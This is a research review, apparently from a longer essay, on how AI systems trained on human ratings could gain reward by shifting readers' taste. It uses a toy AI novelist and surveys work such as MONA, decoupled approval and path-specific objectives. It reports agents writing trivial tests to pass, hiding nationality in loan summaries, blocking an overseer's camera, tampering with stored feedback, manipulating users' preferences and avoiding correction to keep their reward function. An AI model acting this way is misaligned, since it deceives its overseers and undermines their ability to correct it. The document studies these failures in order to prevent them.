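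With short-sighted training, the developer doesn't have to decide which standard is right or recognize a book that steers readers' taste. Readers can keep scoring by their current standard, so the AI follows their taste as it develops. The training also removes the incentive for lock-in, because keeping readers from changing their minds also raises only later scores.

The argument assumes that steering costs something now and pays off only later, and neither is always true.

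### Steering within a single book

In the worked example, a preface that persuades readers before they score the novel raises the same novel's score from 5.5 to 8.0. The gain is immediate, so even the most short-sighted training will reinforce writing such a preface.

Such a preface doesn't have to be very persuasive. The AI's books score 4 + 5w, so each 0.1 that a preface adds to *w* raises the score by half a point. Even if the preface annoyed readers enough to lower the book's score by a full point, it would still be worth writing if it raised *w* by more than 0.2. The separate steering book, by contrast, had to make up a loss of 4 points through higher scores on later books.

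A developer can weaken this incentive by having readers score smaller pieces. Suppose the novel has ten chapters and each raises the readers' weight on polish by 0.05. If readers score the whole book at the end, the persuasion adds 2.5 points. If they score each chapter as they finish it, and training credits the chapter with that score alone, a chapter gains only 0.25 points from its own persuasion. Readers still finish the book with a weight of 0.8 on polish, but no chapter gets credit for raising the scores of later chapters.

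Smaller pieces are also harder to judge fairly. A reader who has finished only chapter two can't tell whether a clue in it will turn out to matter.

### What a longer horizon reveals

Short-sightedness can even encourage some kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that can show its user clickbait, which gets more engagement right away but lowers it later because the user loses faith in the recommendations. With a horizon of one step, the recommender's best choice is always clickbait, but with a longer horizon it can learn that clickbait lowers total engagement. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

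Earlier researchers disagreed about whether a developer should shorten or lengthen the horizon. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because an agent with a five-step horizon cannot try out a ten-step plan in training. It also gives slow influence time to gain more reward than it gives up, as in their theorem about real-time reward. But it can deter influence, because the agent then takes later losses of reward into account.

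The effects can leave no safe horizon. Suppose the AI novelist makes one choice, about its first book. It can write an ordinary book, write the steering book, or write an ordinary book with a blurb that falsely promises a thriller. The blurb raises that book's score to 7.0, but readers then trust the author less and rate every later book one point lower. The totals are as follows.

| Books counted | Ordinary first book | Misleading blurb | Steering book |
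|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 16 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 55 | 47.5 | 73.5 |

The blurb is the best choice over one or two books, and steering is the best choice from three books on. The ordinary book never comes first, though it would with slightly different numbers. If the blurb raised the score only to 6.0, the ordinary book would be the best choice over two books. But a developer would have to know these numbers to find the safe horizon, and the numbers could change with the audience. Carroll and colleagues conclude that changing the horizon alone is not guaranteed to remove every incentive for influence.

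### Selection outside the training step

A myopic update can also be part of a larger process that takes later rewards into account. Krueger and colleagues study this using the idea of *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change that an algorithm's behavior causes in the data it later receives. An AI novelist whose books change its readers' taste causes such a shift.

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests. In both, a learner can do better later by changing its environment now, and a properly myopic learner should ignore the opportunity.

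In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero and is penalized for squared error. Its best prediction in any single round is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error for that number, and the learner makes up for this only in the next round, when the other number is easier to predict.

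The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating loses an agent half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. An agent therefore earns 0 per round if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. Like the steering book, cooperation gives up reward now for a larger reward later, so a myopic agent should defect every time.

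Ordinary myopic training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning machine learning systems. It trains many learners side by side and compares their performance at regular intervals, replacing the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then randomly changes settings such as how fast each one learns.

Each learner's own updates still did not account for the future. But learners that had recently cooperated were receiving the benefits, so they tended to score well in the comparison, and the procedure copied them. With large populations and frequent comparisons, the learners often cooperated, because selection acted on an incentive that the individual updates did not.

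Myopic training can fail without any such selection. When Krueger and colleagues trained an agent using Q-learning that counted only the immediate reward, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated right after cooperating, when the reward was 0, and defected right after defecting, when the reward was −0.5. Cooperating therefore looked about as good as defecting. The AI novelist could make a similar mistake if atmospheric books scored well partly because its earlier books had made readers fond of atmosphere.

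In a third experiment, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click on and put that article at the top. Seeing an article on a topic raised the user's interest in it, and users came back less often if the site served their interests badly. So the network could become more accurate by changing its users' interests or by losing the users who were hard to predict.

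With population-based training, the networks became accurate sooner. Users' interests changed faster and further, and the audience changed faster, usually narrowing to a single type of user after a few hundred steps. The simulation guarantees some change under any training, so the important result is the increase. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only among networks over 60% accurate. Weaker networks caused less. A test on a weak system might therefore miss the problem.

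The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit then goes to the next learner in that copy, raising a competitor's score instead of its own. In the unit tests, this reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary myopic training, although learners in small populations with very frequent comparisons still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

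Context swapping did not work well on the simulated news site, probably because the effects last much longer there. In the prisoner's dilemma, a move affects only the next round, and by then the learner has left. On the news site, users' interests build up over hundreds of steps, and repeated copying makes the learners more alike. When a learner moves to a new group of users, near-copies of it may already have shaped those users.

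Selection of this kind matters most for books that score equally today but affect taste differently. Suppose a developer trains two versions of the AI novelist, each with its own readers, and both write books that score 5.5. One version's books happen to raise its readers' weight on polish by 0.1 a year. Myopic updates don't favor either version. After two years, that version scores 6.5 and the other still scores 5.5, so a developer who keeps the version with the better recent ratings will keep the one that changed its readers' taste.

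If both versions wrote for the same readers, the new taste would help them equally, and the comparison would not favor the version that caused it. Context swapping is meant to do something similar by exchanging audiences, but Krueger and colleagues assume that the copies of the environment don't affect one another, whereas groups of readers can influence each other through shared critics, prizes and friends. A shared audience also doesn't help if the developer compares this year's ratings with last year's and keeps whatever seems to have raised them.

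### Foresight from an overseer

An agent that ignores the future completely is of limited use. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to keep the training myopic and let an overseer do the looking ahead. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For an action *a* in a situation *s*, the agent maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's *approval*, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead adds the rewards the agent actually earns later. The formula resembles Grietzer's, which adds present excellence to a term for the future, but here the overseer supplies the future term.

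Farquhar and colleagues use the path test from *Agent Incentives* to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does have an incentive to control the current approval, so it could still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

Of the three environments used to compare MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, the one most like canon steering involves programming. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a program that is scored on whether it passes those tests. The model thus sets the standard for its own later work. Another model rates the tests for correctness, but it isn't instructed to check whether they cover the whole problem.

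Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with a list already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. With the same ratings, the model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but solved more problems, as measured by tests the researchers had withheld. Both models tried this approach during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

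This success may have depended on the rater. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of MONA's creators, why a myopic model would avoid trivial tests if they were as correct as thorough ones. Lindner answered that the rater probably preferred thorough tests a little, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He considers that preference realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd. But a preface in favor of atmosphere doesn't look odd. If an overseer likes two manuscripts equally, MONA gives the AI no incentive to avoid the one that will shift readers' taste.

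In the second environment, a model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers made nationality predict the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Each match earns 1 point and each mismatch loses 1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training exceeded that limit by describing English applicants' finances more negatively than Welsh applicants'. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its decisions.

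In the third environment, an agent on a small board is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the results from data the MONA team had released. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of games. After training with MONA, it never blocked the camera and completed the task as intended in 99.9%.

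MONA's approval in that test came from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath instead used approval that simple classifiers had learned from examples. The best run still showed no cheating, but the agent completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe. A developer training an AI to write fiction would have to rely on learned approval, because no policy yet writes novels well enough to supply perfect approval.

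### When the overseer's taste has moved

The approval also has to be a judgment of the plan rather than a measurement of its results. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval for a summary on the decision that a separate, frozen model made after reading it. The agent resumed hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, even though its training was still myopic.

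An accurate forecast can have the same effect as a measurement. Suppose the overseer of the AI novelist sets the approval for each book equal to the sum of the ratings they expect the AI's next two books to get. If the overseer correctly predicts how readers will respond, the steering book earns 1.5 + 8 + 8 = 17.5 and an ordinary book earns 5.5 + 5.5 + 5.5 = 16.5. These totals are the same as with a three-book horizon because the approval includes the later ratings, even though the training counts only one step.

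The overseer could judge the future books by today's taste instead. The steering book would then earn only 1.5 + 5.5 + 5.5 = 12.5, and the AI would have no reason to write it. This works only if the overseer's taste hasn't changed, and an overseer whose job is to read the AI's books will probably change along with everyone else.

An overseer who has come to put a weight of 0.8 on polish sees little wrong with a future where all readers do the same, and undervalues the AI's efforts to write with more depth. If the overseer bases approval on expected ratings, the approval also rewards lock-in, because the overseer will disapprove of any book that might revive readers' interest in depth and so lower the AI's ratings back to 5.5.

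Filan raised a similar objection with an example from the researcher Richard Ngo. An AI is writing a book, and its overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the rest will go. The finished book will be pro-AI propaganda, but the overseer foresees only that they will like it or that it will sell, so they approve the paragraph. Lindner agreed that writing such a book could be the best policy even under myopic training. He doubted that training would find that policy, because each early step would have to earn approval by itself, and preparations for a reward hack usually look strange.

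Filan replied with a story about an AI that makes chemicals, one of which happens to make the overseer slightly woozy and content. The overseer predicts that they will approve of the chemical after taking it, so they approve of it now. Training then pushes the AI toward slightly stronger versions, each of which earns more approval than the last. Lindner did not object to the story's logic, and said that later rewards were leaking into the approval. He thought such cases were unlikely in practice.

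They seem more likely in fiction than in chemistry. A slightly more atmospheric novel is still a normal novel, and an overseer who enjoyed the previous one may honestly prefer it. Lindner's argument that the early steps will look strange applies well to blocking a camera, but much less well to changing taste through good books.

Filan also observed that the most dangerous overseer knows a moderate amount. Such an overseer correctly predicts the high ratings but not the reason for them, like an editor who has a good sense of what will sell in two years but no theory of why. An overseer who doesn't foresee the ratings will not reward the plan, and one who understands how the plan will produce them can reject it.

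### The cost to long projects

Myopic training also discourages investments that a developer would want. In the worked example, a myopic AI will not use a book to learn to write with more depth, because its training counts only the 4 points lost, as with the steering book. Lengthening the horizon enough to encourage one investment would also encourage the other, since both become worthwhile at three books.

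Much excellent work takes this kind of patience. A mathematician may spend years developing definitions before proving anything important with them. MONA's main attraction is that an overseer can approve of a practice book and disapprove of a steering book that scores equally badly. This requires the overseer to tell the two apart and to recognize early work that will lead to good work later.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can in principle improve on human experts. If the approval for an action correctly reflects how well an expert would do by taking over after it, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. Lindner expects the improvement to be large, because people can often recognize a good research proposal that they could not have come up with.

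Short-sighted training is limited when an overseer cannot see the value of work in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game where top players first thought its 37th move was a mistake. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn. Filan is less pessimistic because commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and looking ten moves ahead is often enough to understand a program's surprising openings.

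In Go, though, winning can show that a surprising move was good, while a surprising song or novel may succeed only by changing what people like. An overseer who valued a clean guitar tone would probably have given the fuzz riff in "Satisfaction" little approval. When overseers look ahead, they tend to favor the taste they already have, so MONA could slow the legitimate development of a practice as well as an AI's attempts to steer it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because they considered the risks of those systems too limited to justify its drawbacks.

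The conflict is more basic for Grietzer's agent, which would choose a slightly weaker proof that opens up a new field over a stronger one that leads to little. A strictly myopic agent would choose the stronger proof. With MONA, an overseer could reward the weaker proof for what it makes possible, but the agent would then be following the overseer's idea of where mathematics should go, and Grietzer wants the agent itself to care about future mathematics.

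Short-sighted training may also fail to produce a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with a character of its own might pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged. A developer who succeeded in building Grietzer's agent would have given it a character that values its own future excellence. If the agent measured that excellence by whatever standard was current at the time, it would have a reason to change the standard, no matter how short-sighted its training had been.

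## Whether a fixed standard removes the incentive

Short-sighted training gives the agent no credit for any of its effects on later scores, including those a developer would want. A fixed standard keeps the long horizon, but the developer scores every book with the same weights, so a change in readers' taste doesn't change how books are scored.

If the developer in the depth-and-polish example keeps scoring at w = 0.3, each book after the steering book earns 5.5 instead of 8.0.

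| Books counted | Ordinary books only | Steering first, live standard | Steering first, fixed standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 55 | 73.5 | 51 |

Under the fixed standard, steering loses the AI 4 points over any horizon, because it never recovers them on later books. A practice book that raises the AI's depth from 4 to 8 also loses 4 points, but it adds 2.8 points to every book afterward. The fixed standard therefore rewards learning to write better but not steering. It also doesn't require an overseer to tell the two books apart, whereas MONA does.

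An AI scored against a fixed standard can still game that standard, but it has no reason to change readers' taste, as long as their taste doesn't affect its score in some other way.

### Which standard to fix

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the choice with an envelope. If a developer tells an agent to maximize the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't affect that reward. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own reward and put it in. The developer can also refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, which the agent can't change by putting in a note.

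The old note stands for the standard readers held at the start, and the future note stands for the live standard. What the envelope would have contained stands for the standard readers would have held without the AI.

Carroll and colleagues compare several such objectives, and Everitt and colleagues analyze another, which uses the standard in force when the agent makes each choice. If r_t(θ) is the score that a standard θ gives to step t, the agent maximizes the expected value of a different sum of these scores under each objective.

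| Scoring | Sum over steps t |
|---|---|
| Live standard, for comparison | r_t(θ_t) |
| Initial standard | r_t(θ₀) |
| Current standard, for a choice at step k | r_t(θ_k), for steps after k |
| Natural-shift standard | r_t(θ), averaged over the standards θ that the community might hold at step t if the agent did nothing |
| Constrained | r_t(θ_t), but only for policies that leave the standard to develop exactly as it would if the agent did nothing |
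| Privileged standard | r_t(θ*), where θ* is the standard the developer considers correct |

Constrained scoring uses live ratings, so its standard is not really fixed. It instead fixes how the standard develops, by ruling out every policy that would alter that development.

### Planning around a later change

With the initial standard, the developer never updates the scoring. With the current standard, the developer can update it, but when the AI novelist plans this year's book, it scores all future years by this year's standard. If the developer updates the standard, the novelist uses the new one to plan next year's book.

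Everitt and colleagues call this idea *current-RF optimization* (RF stands for reward function) and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for agents that can rewrite their own code. Oddly, such an agent may undo its own work. On the board with rocks and diamonds, it might bring in rocks for a while, then clear them away to make room for diamonds once the user has corrected it.

Whether the agent tries to prevent such a correction depends on how it predicts its own future choices. Suppose the AI novelist can write two kinds of book.

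| Kind of book | Depth | Polish | Score at w = 0.3 | Score at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 7 | 4 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Polished | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 8.0 |

At w = 0.3, the agent writes deep books. If readers' standard moved to w = 0.8 and the developer adopted it, the agent would switch to polished books. Each would score 0.6 points lower by today's standard. An agent that foresees this would therefore give up as much as 6 points to keep readers from changing their minds before it writes its next ten books.

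An agent can also plan as if it will always choose by today's standard. It then expects 6.1 from every later book whatever readers come to think, so it gains nothing by changing or preserving their taste. If the standard does change, it starts writing polished books.

Everitt and colleagues call the agent that foresees the switch *TI-considering* and the other *TI-ignoring* (TI stands for time-inconsistency). They prove that the TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function. On the board, the TI-considering agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

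A developer may get either kind of agent without choosing it. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, a common learning algorithm, naturally produce TI-considering agents, and that Q-learning may produce TI-ignoring ones.

The proofs rest on assumptions about the reward function:

- It is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions.
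- It is *state-based*, so the score for an imagined future depends on what happens in that future and not on which reward function is then in force.
- It is *uninformative*, meaning that it carries no information about how the world works. Only the result for TI-considering agents needs this.

A developer could easily break the state-based assumption by accident. A rule that adds up readers' stars can stay the same for decades, but readers' taste still determines how many stars a book gets. To keep the standard fixed, the developer has to score the books directly, using the old weights.

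Privacy is harder to secure. A reward function may be private when it is a program only the agent uses, but a community's taste also determines which books sell and which authors get contracts.

### The standard readers would have held

The natural-shift standard allows for changes in taste that the AI didn't cause. Suppose that without the AI, readers would have put a weight of 0.3 on polish by the time of its first book, 0.4 by its second and 0.5 by its third. Its ordinary books would then score 5.5, 6.0 and 6.5, or 18 in total. If it used the first book for steering, the total would be 14. Steering would again lose it 4 points, because the AI can't change what readers would have thought without it.

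Everitt and colleagues analyze a close relative, the *counterfactual reward function*, which uses a cautious fixed policy instead of inaction as the comparison. They prove, under the three assumptions above, that the agent's only possible reason to influence the actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This is mostly desirable, though they note that an agent seeking information might interrogate its user by force.

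Armstrong and colleagues give a general condition for learning of this kind. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on which world the agent is in, and the agent's history serves only as evidence about that:

P(R given history) = sum over possible worlds μ of P(R given μ) · P(μ given history)

In their main example, a child who could become a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to be and accepts the answer. The reward is 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", they can choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. An AI novelist that could pick its own panel of critics would be in the same position.

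A weaker condition, being *unriggable*, requires only that no policy can change the expected reward function. This still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent should try to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal so that it earns a point if its opponent wins. The two possible goals, a white win and a black win, remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the reversal, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

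A riggable process can make an agent give up reward by every standard it might learn. Canon steering under a live standard is an example. If the steering book scores 1.5 at both weights, steering loses 4 points over three books with the standard fixed at 0.3 and 6.5 points with it fixed at 0.8, but gains 1 point with live scoring. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy never makes a guaranteed sacrifice of this kind when the process is unriggable.

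They also tested the parents example on a small board, where the agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope. The correct goal was whatever the mother would say. In one version both parents would say "doctor", but until the agent asked, its reward was an even mix of the two goals. It learned to go straight for the money without asking, which scored 4.9 by its own reward and −0.1 by the correct goal. An agent that used the counterfactual method went for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. A company could similarly keep an old standard in force by never surveying its readers.

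All this is hard to apply to a practice such as fiction. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so most of the rules have to be settled in advance, but people modify fiction all the time. The developer would also have to estimate readers' taste in a world without the AI, and the more of the market the AI supplies, the less evidence there is about that world.

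A counterfactual standard also leaves out what people learn from the agent's work. For example, the POLARIS researchers penalized purple prose in response to their own models' stories, so a standard based on a world without those models might lack that penalty. More generally, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may ignore an update that would not have occurred under the cautious policy. The standard would also leave out merits that people first discovered in the agent's work. If an AI had recorded the first great fuzz riff, its developer would have kept scoring the AI by the taste of listeners who had never heard one.

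Constrained scoring is stricter still. Almost any novel affects what its readers expect from the next one, so publishing nothing may be the only way to leave taste exactly as it would have been. Carroll and colleagues found that inaction was the only optimal policy under this objective in most of their toy examples.

### A standard the developer considers correct

The developer could instead decide what good fiction is and score every book by that standard. Carroll and colleagues call this *privileged reward*. Its best-known versions are based on what people would want if they knew more or were free of certain biases.

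The developer doesn't need to know the correct standard in full. In what Everitt and colleagues call *direct learning*, the agent treats the standard as an unknown fact and people's judgments as evidence about it. Under adapted versions of the three assumptions, the agent's only reason to influence those judgments is to make them more informative.

The agent never observes the correct standard, so it can't learn from data how people's judgments relate to that standard. The designer has to specify that relationship. If the designer assumes that readers always judge honestly by the correct standard, the agent will treat a taste for polish that it created in them as evidence that polish is good. If the designer tells the agent to discount judgments it has influenced, it will also discount the judgments of readers who learned something from its books.

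Privileged scoring removes the direct reward for steering. But when a practice has no agreed standard, it also means the company decides a question that critics and writers are still arguing about. Readers have no particular reason to accept the result as excellence in fiction rather than as the company's opinion.

### When taste brings resources

The privacy assumption fails when a community's standard also determines who gets its money and attention. Suppose that after the steering book, readers who now love polish buy so many of the AI's books that its developer can pay for better training, which lifts its depth from 4 to 6. Even at w = 0.3, each later book then scores

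0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9

This is 1.4 points more than before. Steering still earns less over three books (15.3 points against 16.5), but it earns more over four (22.2 against 22). With discounted rewards, it earns more if the discount factor γ is above about 0.74.

The later books are better by the original standard, but the problem is how the AI got the support. At w = 0.3, the human rival was writing books that scored 6.8, compared with the AI's 5.5, and might have done more with the same money. Something similar could happen in mathematics, where a field's view of what is important influences who gets research posts and students.

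In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a method that can remove this incentive. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. People's political beliefs are one example. The agent maximizes only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

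In their simplest example, an agent is fetching ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plan as if the person will stay put, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, though, it will take the short path.

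To calculate the objective, the developer replaces the delicate part with the value it would have had under some default. That default can come from a policy the developer trusts, from a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or from its value at the start. Farquhar and colleagues show that many earlier proposals amount to one of these choices. For example, a frozen model of a person's preferences uses their starting value as the default, and a counterfactual reward function takes its default from a trusted policy.

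Their version goes further because the replacement applies to everything that depends on taste, including sales. If readers had stayed at 0.3, the steering book would not have brought in the extra money. The AI's depth would have stayed at 4 and its later books at 5.5, so steering would have lost the usual 4 points.

But a developer can't run the book market twice. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't identify such effects over more than one step, so the developer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. Somebody also has to decide what counts as delicate. If the developer counted the AI's reputation as delicate, along with readers' taste, the AI would get no reward for gaining readers' trust through good work.

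Removing the incentive also does not remove the side effects. Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of their method on the simulated news site from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. All three slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that behavior with no incentive behind it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because many different influences shape them. Taste in fiction would be less stable if one producer wrote most of the books.

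### Judging a book the agent did not publish

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an approach that needs no frozen standard. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer. An action that corrupts the supervisor's judgment therefore affects the score of the other action drawn, which is no more likely than usual to be a corrupting one.

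"Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval" studies agents that get feedback on an action chosen independently of the one they take. It proves that corruption of this feedback cancels out of the average training update if it adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. In REALab, where agents could move the blocks that stored their feedback, standard reinforcement learning led to tampering in 78% of episodes. Training agents to seek only immediate approval reduced this to 18%, and one version of decoupled approval reduced it to 6%. An agent that received the true rewards also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. The approval in these tests came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so it was more reliable than a person's would be.

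Canon steering violates the assumption behind the proof, because a change in weights does not raise all scores equally. When w goes from 0.3 to 0.8, a book like the AI's gains 2.5 points and a book like the rival's loses 2. Suppose the AI publishes an essay in praise of polish and then asks a critic about an unpublished manuscript. If the essay worked, the critic will favor polished manuscripts, and training will make the AI more likely to produce them. Uesato and colleagues call this kind of exception *self-aggrandizing actions* and suspect that their method can still work if such actions are rare, but an AI that always writes in one style would take them constantly.

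### Refreshing the standard

Few developers would want to score novels by the taste of 2026 forever. Suppose the developer of the AI novelist scores the first three books by the standard readers held at the start, and the next three by the standard readers hold after the third book.

| | First three books | Next three books | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary books only | 16.5 | 16.5 | 33 |
| Steering before the refresh | 12.5 | 24 | 36.5 |

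The refresh makes steering worthwhile again, because it turns a fixed standard into a live one that updates less often. Two books after the refresh are enough to make up the 4 points. The AI can steer with the first, second or third book and do equally well without discounting, but with discounting the third is best because the loss comes later. A developer who checked readers' taste after two books would then find nothing unusual.

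The refresh can also reward lock-in. If readers were losing interest in polish and would put no weight on it by the fourth book, ordinary books would score 5.5 three times and 4.0 three times, for a total of 28.5. If the AI could give up 4 points to write a book that kept that weight at 0.3, it would score 12.5 before the refresh and 16.5 after it, for a total of 29.

The developer can prevent both by treating the books between refreshes as a separate episode, so that scores after a refresh can't reinforce a steering book from before it. But the AI also gets no credit for a practice book whose benefits come after the refresh, so it has somewhat less reason to work toward long-term improvement. Longer episodes would give it more reason to do so, but its standard would be further out of date by the end of each one. The standard can still drift, as it can whenever a developer retrains a reward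 model on fresh judgments.

### Lock-in and the writer's curse

An agent can have reason to influence people even if nobody ever updates the standard, because the old standard may favor actions that keep people as they are. Suppose Bob, the conspiracy theorist in Carroll and colleagues' example, already believes in conspiracies when the developer records his preferences. By those preferences, showing him more conspiracy content is always the best action. If Bob later changed his mind by chance, the AI would go back to showing him the content and make him a believer again.

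They describe a milder case with a therapy chatbot. Its user, Charlie, starts out endorsing some unhealthy patterns of thought, and the developer trains the chatbot over long conversations to satisfy the preferences he had at the start. Charlie might have come to question those patterns, but the chatbot would probably encourage them. The equivalent for fiction would be an AI critic that a publisher had trained on the taste of 2026, and that kept recommending the books that had formed that taste.

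A fixed standard can also lead an agent to push people away from that standard. Carroll and colleagues give an example called the *writer's curse*, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could persuade him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. An assistant that uses his initial preferences will get him to become a poet and keep him at it, although every step of that life scores −10 under his new preferences.

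Readers could be harmed in a similar way. Suppose an AI learns to write demanding novels with a depth of 9 and a polish of 4, which score 7.5 at w = 0.3. After some years, these novels have exhausted readers, who move to w = 0.9, where the same novels score 4.5. The AI keeps writing them because they still score 7.5 on the developer's standard.

The AI in this case gains nothing from its readers' exhaustion, and it would write the same novels if their taste never changed. It has no incentive to change their taste under the path test, but it does under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition. The distinction makes little difference to readers who are tired of demanding novels.

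### What a frozen taste misses

Image generators already provide evidence of how fixed standards can affect a practice. Developers often train them with a reward model that predicts which pictures people will find attractive. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how such models treat deliberately unattractive pictures.

In one study, a language model rewrote 300 ordinary image descriptions to ask for qualities such as poor lighting or a bleak mood. Image generators then made one picture from each original description and one from each rewritten one. The reward model HPSv3 correctly identified which picture better fit the rewritten description only 38.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing. BLIP, an older model that only matches pictures to text, was right 96.5% of the time, and five other reward models ranged from 56.5% to 85.1%. The language model that rewrote the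 descriptions also supplied the correct answers, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human raters.

HPSv3 also gave low scores to established art. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of twelve on a leaderboard made up mostly of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while AI pictures in a conventionally attractive style typically score between 10 and 15. In another test, 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain and similar effects scored an average of 5.90 points lower than clean AI-made pictures of the same subjects, even though the requests included those effects.

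A generator can pick up this taste in training. Guo and colleagues examined a generator trained using an earlier version of HPSv3. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made for the unconventional request fit that request no better than the picture it made for the ordinary one. But Google's Nano Banana could make both conventional and unconventional pictures well, so a capable generator need not have such narrow taste.

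The age of a standard is only part of the problem. HPSv3 is recent, and many people today admire *The Scream*. But HPSv3's developers trained it only on pairs of pictures where they were more than 95% confident of the annotators' preference, which removed most of the disagreement from the data. A fixed standard could be broader if it included minority tastes. But Guo and colleagues also point out that critics at first rejected Expressionism and abstract art. Even a broad sample of opinion from 1893 would probably have undervalued Munch.

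A fixed scorer can also influence a practice by determining what later models learn from. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) studied the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select the training pictures for the first versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They ran the predictor on paintings from the online encyclopedia WikiArt and counted how many passed 6.5, a score that researchers often treat as the cutoff for high quality.

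| Paintings | Number scored | Number at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes | 214 | 208 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 0 |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 12 |
| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 0 |

The predictor learned from ratings given mainly by English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Taylor and colleagues did not measure whether the filter changed what the public likes. But if a generator is trained only on pictures above the cutoff, its training set will include many street scenes like those of Cortès and almost no Cubism, and its users will see more pictures of the same kind. The predictor has no incentive or plan to preserve the preferences it learned, but filtering with it could still make those preferences harder for a community to revise.

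## Telling self-serving change from legitimate development

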